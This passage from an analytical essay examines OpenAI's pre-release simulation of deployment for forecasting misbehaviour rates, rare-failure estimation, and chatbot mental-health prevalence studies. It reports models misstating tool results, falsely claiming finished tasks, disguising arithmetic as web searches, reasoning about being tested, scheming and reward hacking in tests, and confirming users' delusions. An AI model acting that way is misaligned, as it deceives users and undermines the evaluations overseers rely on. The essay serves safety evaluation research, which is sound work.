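3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet, and the team adds any that matter to its list.
5. The team freezes the instructions for a grader, which then labels every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, and the team fixes this before it looks at any results from real use.
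6. After release, the same grader labels a random sample of the new model's real replies, and the team compares the two rates.

The simulation covers only one reply per conversation. The old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the simulation will miss cases where the new model would gradually change the direction of a conversation over twenty messages. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

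### The conversations and the categories

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all of them from 12 to 26 March 2026. All four were "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it removed identifying details first. It left out temporary chats, its own employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models) and Codex, its coding agent. It also left out conversations with file attachments, which its software could not yet process. The results therefore describe ordinary consumer chats and reveal little about coding agents or business use. People who opt out or choose a temporary chat may also be the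 ones with something sensitive to discuss.

The team forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, sexual content and unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or misstating what a tool returned. OpenAI counts these nine as misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what its developers intended.

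### Three registered hypotheses

The team recorded its forecasts and its planned tests on the Open Science Framework, a public archive that researchers use to commit themselves before they see their data. It registered three hypotheses:

- The simulation would forecast rates more accurately than assuming they would stay at GPT-5.2's level.
- It would forecast them more accurately than OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave.
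- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT at a rate of about 0.003% or more.

The Challenging Prompts only measure how often a model fails on difficult prompts, so the team had to convert that rate into a forecast for ordinary use. For each category, they fitted a line relating the failure rate on difficult prompts to the rate in ordinary use across three earlier models, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate in ordinary use. This is a fairly weak baseline for comparison because each line is fitted to only three points.

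For the first two hypotheses, the team scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N replies, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Lower scores are better. The team subtracted the rival forecast's score from the simulation's in each category and averaged the differences. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The team therefore tried every combination of plus and minus signs and counted how many produced an average at least as low as the real one. The Challenging Prompts cover nine categories, so there are 512 combinations. In the final analysis, 24 of them produced an average that low, so p = 24/512, or 0.047.

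### When OpenAI fixed the forecasts

That analysis used the second of two sets of forecasts. OpenAI registered the first on 6 March, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the second on 20 April, when people had been using GPT-5.4 for over six weeks. Williams and colleagues state that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the second set was made without knowledge of the results, but it would have come too late to inform a decision about release.

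| Forecasts | Against unchanged rates | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First set, 6 March | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| Second set, 20 April | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Second set, after corrections | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

Even the first set of forecasts may have been fixed slightly after the release. Williams and colleagues describe it as preceding the release, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which reports the model's safety tests, is dated 5 March. The measurement window was to open seven days after release and opened on 12 March, which also points to a release on 5 March. This matters little, since hardly anyone could have used the model by the time the forecasts were fixed.

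The team made the corrections in the last row after seeing the outcomes. It found a programming error in the difficult-prompt forecasts, and fixing it made them stronger. It also found that someone had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both corrections, since they counted against its own method. But because of them, the result of 0.047 no longer comes from a test fixed in advance, and Williams and colleagues say it should not be called confirmatory. The forecasts that existed around the time of release did not significantly beat either rival.

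### How close the forecasts came

The table shows eight of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000. The last column is the observed-to-expected ratio.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 |
| Misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
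| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2. In 15 of the 20 categories, the forecast was within a factor of two of the observed rate, and the median error was a factor of about 1.5. But using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast puts 13 categories within a factor of two, with the same median error. The five forecasts that missed by more than a factor of two were all too low, which is the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to release a model.

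Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where it mattered, coming closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5 times. I would discount this comparison heavily, because it selects the categories in which the old rate was certain to be wrong by at least that much, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

Both p-values also depend on a handful of categories, because common behaviours weigh most in the score. With the fabricated-facts category excluded, the simulation would have scored better on average than the unchanged rates. OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details from conversations leads to false positives in that category (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). The simulation's advantage over the difficult prompts comes almost entirely from sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism.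 In non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 passed every difficult prompt, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the method look more accurate than it is, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets the rough order right will correlate strongly with the outcome.

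### The search for new misbehaviour

The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, so the third hypothesis held up. The limit of 0.003% comes from the sample size. The team treated a behaviour as detectable if it appeared at least ten times in 700,000 replies. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000, or about 0.003%, should appear about 20 times and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. Allowing for up to ten new behaviours brings the total chance of missing one to 5%.

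This calculation assumes that the audit never overlooks a behaviour that appears ten times, and there is little evidence for that. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was unusually common. OpenAI ran a more demanding test on a different monitor, which checks its internal coding agents. For this test, OpenAI deleted known categories of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at least 2 out of 4 for severity, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3, the level at which staff normally read the transcript.

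### Predicting the direction of change

OpenAI's most prominent result is that the simulation correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. These cases come from three releases and include only disallowed content, because the difficult prompts don't cover the other categories. They also include only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This threshold excludes very small changes, such as the fall in unsafe replies about self-harm from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, where it would be unreasonable to mark a forecast wrong for predicting a rise.

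Still, the threshold makes a large difference. Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. In the 14 cases below the threshold, the difficult prompts were slightly ahead, with nine right to the simulation's eight. Only four of the 13 large changes involved GPT-5.4, and the team analysed the other nine already knowing the outcomes. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors were also ties, in which they predicted no change because no model before GPT-5.5 had failed any of the extremism prompts. The team scored these ties as misses. Without them, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10, which still favours the simulation, but by much less. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the 92% and the 54% but left out the failure to beat a forecast of unchanged rates.

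### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2. In 700,000 replies, those rates correspond to about 12 and 246 cases, a difference far too large to be chance. The forecast also implied that the rate would fall by 85% from GPT-5.2's 11.0, but it tripled.

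The team separated two sources of error to find out why forecasts missed. It ran GPT-5.4 in simulation on GPT-5.4's own conversations and compared the results with the model's real replies. The model and the conversations were the same, so any difference must come from the simulated environment. It then measured the effect of a change in what people were asking by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies to GPT-5.2's conversations with its simulated replies to its own conversations.

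The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main fault was generating the simulated replies with different software than ChatGPT uses. They have since fixed this. A developer can look for this kind of fault before release by simulating the old model and comparing the result with how that model actually behaved. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-5.5, with a median error of a factor of 1.2.

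Changes in the conversations may be harder to deal with. For the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this variation came from OpenAI changing ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks. A forecast checked over a different fortnight could therefore have looked noticeably better or worse. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

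### Whether the model could detect a test

Another advantage of replaying real conversations is that they don't look like tests. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected the results of alignment tests and made one test nearly useless. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the testing organisation Apollo Research examined before release. Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model said so often that it was being tested that Apollo did not think it had learned much.

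Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each transcript was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how it was being overseen.

| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
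|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |

Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. The detector also correctly labelled at least 98.9% of ordinary coding and mathematics tests. It relied mostly on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

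This is probably the method's clearest success. A model that saw the simulation as a test should have produced higher figures for it than for real use, but all three are slightly lower. This doesn't prove that a model could never tell a simulated conversation from a real one. A reply under the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests the figures are lower because models tend to become suspicious when a tool fails or a file changes unexpectedly, which may happen more in real use.

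### Coding agents

Coding agents are much harder to simulate because they act on things outside the conversation. An agent may run hundreds of commands, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage being forecast.

OpenAI's solution is to have a second model simulate the response to each command. The team tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which employees had used Codex. It gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then tried to tell each real session from its simulated version. Without these aids, the judge mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

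That makes the simulation realistic by one model's assessment, but the forecasts from it could still be inaccurate. Williams and colleagues forecast GPT-5.5's behaviour as a coding agent but don't compare those forecasts with how it later behaved.

### Could outsiders do this?

Outsiders don't have recent ChatGPT conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million older ones. Its researchers gave free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to have their chats published. OpenAI took a random sample of 100,000 of these conversations, had its newer models rewrite the final reply in each, graded the new replies, and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in its private data.

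For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is better than one might expect, since the WildChat conversations are two or three years old and about two thirds of them contain at most two user messages.

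Some forecasts were much further off than the average. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, so an outsider could forecast 10 cases per 100,000 when the true figure was 100. The sample is also small for the rarest behaviours. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 100,000 replies shows only that the rate is below 3 per 100,000, and GPT-5.4's rate in one category was 2.2 per 100,000.

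Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, which makes deception harder to judge. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 times to 3.1 times in the three-model test, a difference that could be due to chance. In the five-model test, it rose from 3.6 times to 4.0 times. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

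Forecasts based on WildChat were far less accurate for behaviour connected with agents, such as misstating tool results or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group and found errors about 37 times as large as in the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across all eight misalignment categories, including these six. The researchers describe it as a "raw" error, so a few categories with almost no cases in WildChat may account for its size. It is more certain that a gap exists, since the difference was also statistically significant on a measure that allows for small counts. People in 2023 were not asking ChatGPT to carry out long tasks with tools, so their conversations give a model few opportunities to misbehave in these ways.

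Another limit of public data is that outsiders can use it to make a forecast but not to check one. OpenAI knew how accurate the WildChat forecasts were only because it had real conversations with the released models. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', since it consists of ChatGPT conversations. They encourage other developers to run the same comparison on their own data.

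Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies, using 10,000 WildChat prompts and GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment test, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical (correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll admit that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking barely changed when they used o3 as the judge instead, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

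### One company, one grader

The main study has the same problem. OpenAI made the forecast, wrote the grader's instructions, ran the grader on both sets of replies and reported the result. Nobody outside the company could repeat the check, because the conversations are private.

Using the same grader before and after release is sensible because it avoids differences between graders, but it also means that the grader's mistakes tend to cancel out in the comparison. Suppose that 40 in every 100,000 replies contain some behaviour, both in the simulation and in use, and that the grader catches half of them. The forecast and the observed rate will both be 20, so the forecast will look perfect although the true rate is twice as high. If the grader also wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds about 10 per 100,000 to both figures and pulls the ratio between them towards 1. Several of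 GPT-5.4's measured rates are only slightly above 10 per 100,000.

The study therefore shows that OpenAI can predict what its grader will flag. It doesn't show whether the grader is right. Correcting for the grader's errors requires knowing its sensitivity and specificity. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but they don't report these rates. An outside auditor could estimate them without repeating the whole study, by having people check a sample of flagged replies under OpenAI's privacy rules and by testing the grader on known examples of each behaviour.

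A company can change how it measures its own models, even for good reasons, and so make its earlier forecasts hard to check. In April 2026 OpenAI forecast that 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would violate its harassment policy, while warning that its estimates sometimes had "significant biases". In July it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its next series. But in the same July analysis, the two models' harassment rates did not differ significantly, so most of the drop must come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment. OpenAI acknowledged that these changes made it infeasible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, and said it would prioritise fair checks in future. Such checks require a company to keep the old version of its software running until they are done.

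### Failures too rare for the sample

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. At that rate, a service with a hundred million conversations a day would have ten such failures each day.

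One partial answer is stratified sampling, which means looking harder where failures are likely and then correcting for having done so. The auditor divides conversations into groups, samples each separately and weights the results by the groups' real sizes:

rate = Σ (group's share of all conversations) × (failures found in group / conversations sampled from group)

Suppose a classifier marks 1% of conversations as risky, for example because they mention weapons. The auditor samples 500,000 conversations from the risky group and 500,000 from the rest, and finds five failures in the first sample and none in the second. The estimated failure rate is 0.01 × 5/500,000 + 0.99 × 0/500,000, or one in ten million. A random sample of one million conversations would probably have contained no failures.

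The estimate's weak point is the other 99% of conversations. Finding no failures in 500,000 of them shows only that their failure rate is below 6 in a million, a limit about 60 times the estimate. The estimate is believable only if the classifier puts nearly all the dangerous conversations in the risky group, and the classifier is most likely to miss new kinds of failure. OpenAI has since announced LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose which conversations are most worth evaluating.

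Extrapolation goes further by estimating the rate of failures that nobody has seen. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* (2025) estimated the probability that each of many prompts would produce a harmful reply, which might be one in a thousand for one prompt and one in a billion for another. The highest probability in a set tends to rise as the set grows, because a larger set is more likely to include an unusually dangerous prompt. If the rise is regular, a researcher can measure it on thousands of prompts and extend the curve to the millions that users will send. The forecast fails if the trend changes beyond the tested range or if users send different kinds of prompts from those tested.

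Another approach changes the model instead of the prompts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes creating deliberately unsafe versions of a model, which produce harmful replies often enough to study. The researcher then uses importance sampling, which weights each harmful reply by the probability that the real model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. The average weight across all replies, counting harmless ones as zero, estimates how often the real model would write a harmful reply.

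Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also start from a less safe version, but they blend it with the real model in varying proportions and extrapolate to the real one. On a small model, Qwen 3 4B, they needed only a thirtieth as many samples as ordinary testing. A reader replied with a counterexample. If the unsafe version insults people with the word "numbskull" and the real model's rare insult is "buffoon", blending in more of the unsafe version makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation follows the wrong insult and underestimates how often the real model is rude.

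All of these techniques need prompts that resemble what people will send after release, and a new feature can suddenly change what people send. If a developer gives its chatbot access to users' email, the old conversations will contain no requests to send email. The four models in OpenAI's study were similar enough for conversations with one to stand in for conversations with the next. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that the method would still work after a larger jump in what models can do.

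## Chatbots and users in distress: usage figures without a prior estimate

OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were about the model's replies. In October 2025, five months before that release, the company had published estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal planning, of psychosis or mania, or of strong attachment to the chatbot. These figures can't show whether OpenAI had judged the risk correctly, because neither it nor any other large developer seems to have published an expected rate beforehand. They also don't show how much of the distress, if any, came from using the chatbot.

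### What developers said beforehand

The large developers' risk frameworks of 2024 and 2025, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were mostly about catastrophes such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o did discuss emotional reliance. Some early testers had written to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and OpenAI called for more study but gave no figure for how common such reliance was.

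When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it had tests for self-harm but none for emotional reliance or for signs of delusion, psychosis or mania. It introduced tests for these in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and ran them on the August model, which gave acceptable replies in 51% of the emotional-reliance cases and 27% of the mental-health cases. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly and warns that the error rates don't represent average use, so the results don't show that the model failed most users in distress. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI made both tests part of its standard review before release.

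Anthropic had no baseline either. It deliberately excluded the reinforcement of delusions and conspiracy theories from an earlier study of how people use its chatbot Claude for advice and companionship.

Most developers publish much less than these two. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that developers attach to models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and in 52,983 of those the developer had not filled in the template's placeholder for risk details. 9,668 cards, or 2%, named any risk.

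The researchers then compared the risks in these cards with two other collections: a repository of 967 risks from academic and industry frameworks, and the AI Incident Database, which had 869 incidents at the time. The table shows the share of each collection that fell into four of the study's seven categories.

| Category | Developers' cards | Researchers' frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
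| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mainly about bias and toxic content (44% of the risks they named) and technical failures (37%). These categories accounted for 27% and 24% of the incidents, so developers were right to worry about them. But they largely overlooked fraud and manipulation, which depend on what people do with a model and are harder to see from test results.

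The last row doesn't show that researchers exaggerate overreliance. The percentages are shares of a list of incidents from news reports, not rates of harm. A journalist can report a deepfake scam the day after it happens, but growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event to report. The sorting is also imprecise. GPT-4o assigned the incidents to categories, and in a test on risks that people had already sorted, it chose the same category 83% of the time. A chatbot that encouraged a suicide could reasonably go under overreliance, toxic content or technical failure.

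### OpenAI's figures

For each kind of distress, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a share of the users active in a given week and a share of all messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the user shares into numbers of people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

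| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs, so adding them would overstate the total. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

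Converting a weekly figure to a yearly one also requires knowing how long people stay in the group. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. OpenAI could find the total by counting distinct users over a year, but it has not published that count.

To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of distress, which it calls taxonomies, and used automated systems to detect it. It calls the results initial estimates that may change materially as its methods improve, and says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

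OpenAI did not publish the system's error rates. If the system wrongly flagged 5 in every 10,000 users who had no signs of psychosis or mania, about 400,000 of the 560,000 weekly flags would be false. The system could also miss users who did have signs. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI says that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was. That classifier may not be the one behind the prevalence figures, but its errors show that this kind of system can miss serious cases.

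### How far clinicians agreed

OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors, and reports that they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies were desirable. OpenAI has not said how often clinicians would agree that a given user showed signs of mania or suicidal intent, so the agreement rate can't be used to judge the accuracy of the prevalence figures.

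Even as a measure of the replies, 71% to 77% is modest, because some agreement happens by chance. If two clinicians each call half the replies undesirable at random, they will agree 50% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With chance agreement at 50%, 71% gives a kappa of 0.42 and 77% gives 0.54, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

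OpenAI also reports that an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 greatly reduced undesirable replies. The size of the reduction, shown in the table, depends heavily on who measured it and on what. The column for automated tests is calculated from the published scores.

| Area | Real use | Automated tests | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusion | 65% | 89% | 39% |
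| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

Some of the spread comes from different baselines, since the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o and the other two columns use the August version of GPT-5. The automated tests also favour the new model, because a test made of cases that earlier models got wrong will give those models low scores. A replacement will look better on it even if it makes just as many mistakes on other cases.

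None of the columns shows how many undesirable replies people received. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received one reply a week, 84,000 would still get an undesirable reply in the first case and 4,200 in the second. These rates are invented, but OpenAI must have had the real ones to calculate the reduction.

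OpenAI's later forecasts do count bad replies. In March 2026 its grader flagged 32.1 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies for emotional reliance. In October 2025 the company had estimated that 0.03% of messages, or 30 per 100,000, showed heightened attachment. If both figures covered the same kind of conversation, nearly every such message would have received a bad reply, which is hard to reconcile with the 97% score on the automated test. The definitions probably differ. The two figures also cover different groups of users, so the later one is not an update of the earlier one.

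### Prevalence and causation

There are at least three reasons why many chatbot users might be in distress. Distress is common, so any service with 800 million users will have many distressed users. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already struggling. Using the chatbot may also make some users feel worse. OpenAI's figures would look the same in each case.

The second explanation is true of some users. According to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. Several families have alleged the third explanation in court. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old Californian, who allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. A court with the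 full transcript may be able to decide what happened to one person, but such cases can't show how often it happens.

Comparing OpenAI's shares with rates in the general population can't establish whether ChatGPT's users are more distressed than other people, or why. In the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in 2023. That is about nine times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year instead of a week. If each of those adults had spent between five and six weeks of the year planning, and had told ChatGPT about it every week, the weekly share would have been 0.15%. If they had planned for two weeks and half of them had told ChatGPT, it would have been 0.03%. The survey also covers only American adults, while ChatGPT has users around the world, including teenagers.

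To identify a cause, researchers need to compare people who differ in their use of the chatbot but are otherwise alike. A randomised trial is the best way to do this. Nobody could ethically assign people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, but companies often release features gradually anyway, so a company could randomly choose which users get a new safeguard first and compare the groups. The safeguard might be a model that flatters users less, or earlier referral to a crisis line.

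Such a trial would have to be large. About 0.6% of American adults attempt suicide in a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of one fifth, from 0.6% to 0.72%, a trial would need to follow about 71,000 people in each group for a year. That is far more than most university studies enroll, but a tiny share of ChatGPT's users. The trial would also need outcomes from outside the chat, such as hospital records that participants had agreed to share, because researchers can't tell from a chat log whether a person who stopped writing recovered, switched to another chatbot or died.

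Where a trial is impossible, researchers can recruit people before they start using a chatbot heavily, measure their mental health, and follow heavy and light users who began in a similar state. Unmeasured differences remain a problem, because someone whose marriage is ending may both talk to a chatbot more and become depressed. Researchers can also compare each person with themselves, for instance by checking whether people who had a psychiatric emergency used a chatbot more in the week before it than in an ordinary week a few months earlier. This removes the effect of fixed differences between people, such as a family history of mental illness. But a developing crisis may make someone use a chatbot more, so it matters whether the increase began before the crisis did.

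There is little evidence of this quality so far. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the US Congressional Research Service, found that much of what is known comes from short-term studies or company disclosures. She suggests that Congress consider funding studies that follow users for longer.

### Anthropic's study of distorted beliefs and choices

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring harm because they look at what the chatbot does as well as the user's state. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025, using a tool that summarises conversations without showing them to researchers. They studied how often a conversation might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call this "situational disempowerment".

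A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the main figures measure the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 graded each of three kinds as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a severe case of "reality distortion", Claude confirms a delusion or gives fabricated information. In a severe case of the second kind, the user systematically hands over moral judgments to Claude, and in a severe case of the third, the user leaves Claude to make decisions in many areas of life.

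Severe reality distortion was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations. The other two each occurred in 0.01% to 0.1%. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis. The combined rate of moderate and severe ratings of any kind was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but below 1% in software development, which made up around 40% of use. A company could therefore lower its overall rate by attracting more programmers, even if its conversations about relationships became no safer.

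The conversations are more worrying than one would expect from the rates. In one group, users described being followed or watched, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof of a conspiracy, with replies like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, users asked over 50 to 100 exchanges or more what to write to a romantic interest, and sent Claude's wording nearly unchanged. Claude rarely fabricated things outright. More often it agreed with what a user already believed, and the user then built on that.

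The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it wrote and then shown signs of regret, such as saying "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases involving moral judgments.

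They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because someone may regret a message without going back to tell Claude. This is plausible only if the grader raises few false alarms. The 0.018% is about 270 conversations, out of about 13,000 that the grader rated moderate or severe for action distortion. If it wrongly flagged regret in 1% of those 13,000, about half of the 270 would be mistakes.

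The validation is too coarse to settle this. The grader's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this measure counts a moderate case rated severe as agreement. The study's analysis of reality distortion draws on 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, of which about 1,100 would be severe at the published rate. If a tenth of the other 6,000 or so should have been rated severe, the severe rate would rise by about half. An initial filter also missed roughly one in ten of the conversations that should have been graded. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as precise.

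To look for a trend, the researchers graded more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. They don't attribute the increase to the new models, because it was gradual and the kind of person who leaves a rating may have changed. For example, if better models make fewer simple errors for users to complain about, personal conversations will make up more of the rated sample.

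Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to the average conversation. Users who had apparently adopted a false belief were also more satisfied than average, while those who regretted an action were less satisfied. A company that relied on user ratings to detect this kind of harm would therefore tend to miss users who had come to believe something false.

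### Why the two companies' figures can't be compared

Anthropic's 0.076% for severe reality distortion and OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence and doesn't show that the two chatbots have the same problem to the same degree. OpenAI counts people who show signs of illness, however well ChatGPT responds, while Anthropic counts conversations in which Claude misleads someone, whether or not that person is ill.

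The units also differ. In OpenAI's figures, the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages, because a user counts as affected if even one of their messages that week shows the signs. Anthropic counted conversations, a unit between messages and users. It could not count people because it examined each conversation separately.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, December 2025 |
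|---|---|---|
| What counts | Signs of distress or attachment in the user | Conversations that could distort beliefs, judgments or actions |
| Unit | Weekly users, and messages | Conversations |
| Depends on the chatbot's reply | No | Yes, for reality distortion |
| Published error rates | None | Agreement within one severity level |
| Looks for harm that followed | No | Only if the user mentions it in the same conversation |

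Sharma and colleagues published their grading instructions so that other companies could apply the same definitions, which would solve part of this problem, but an outsider would still need access to the conversations. *Enabling independent research* describes a spring 2026 pilot in which Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of Claude usage data. If Anthropic extended that access to studies of distress and delusion, outsiders could check its rates.

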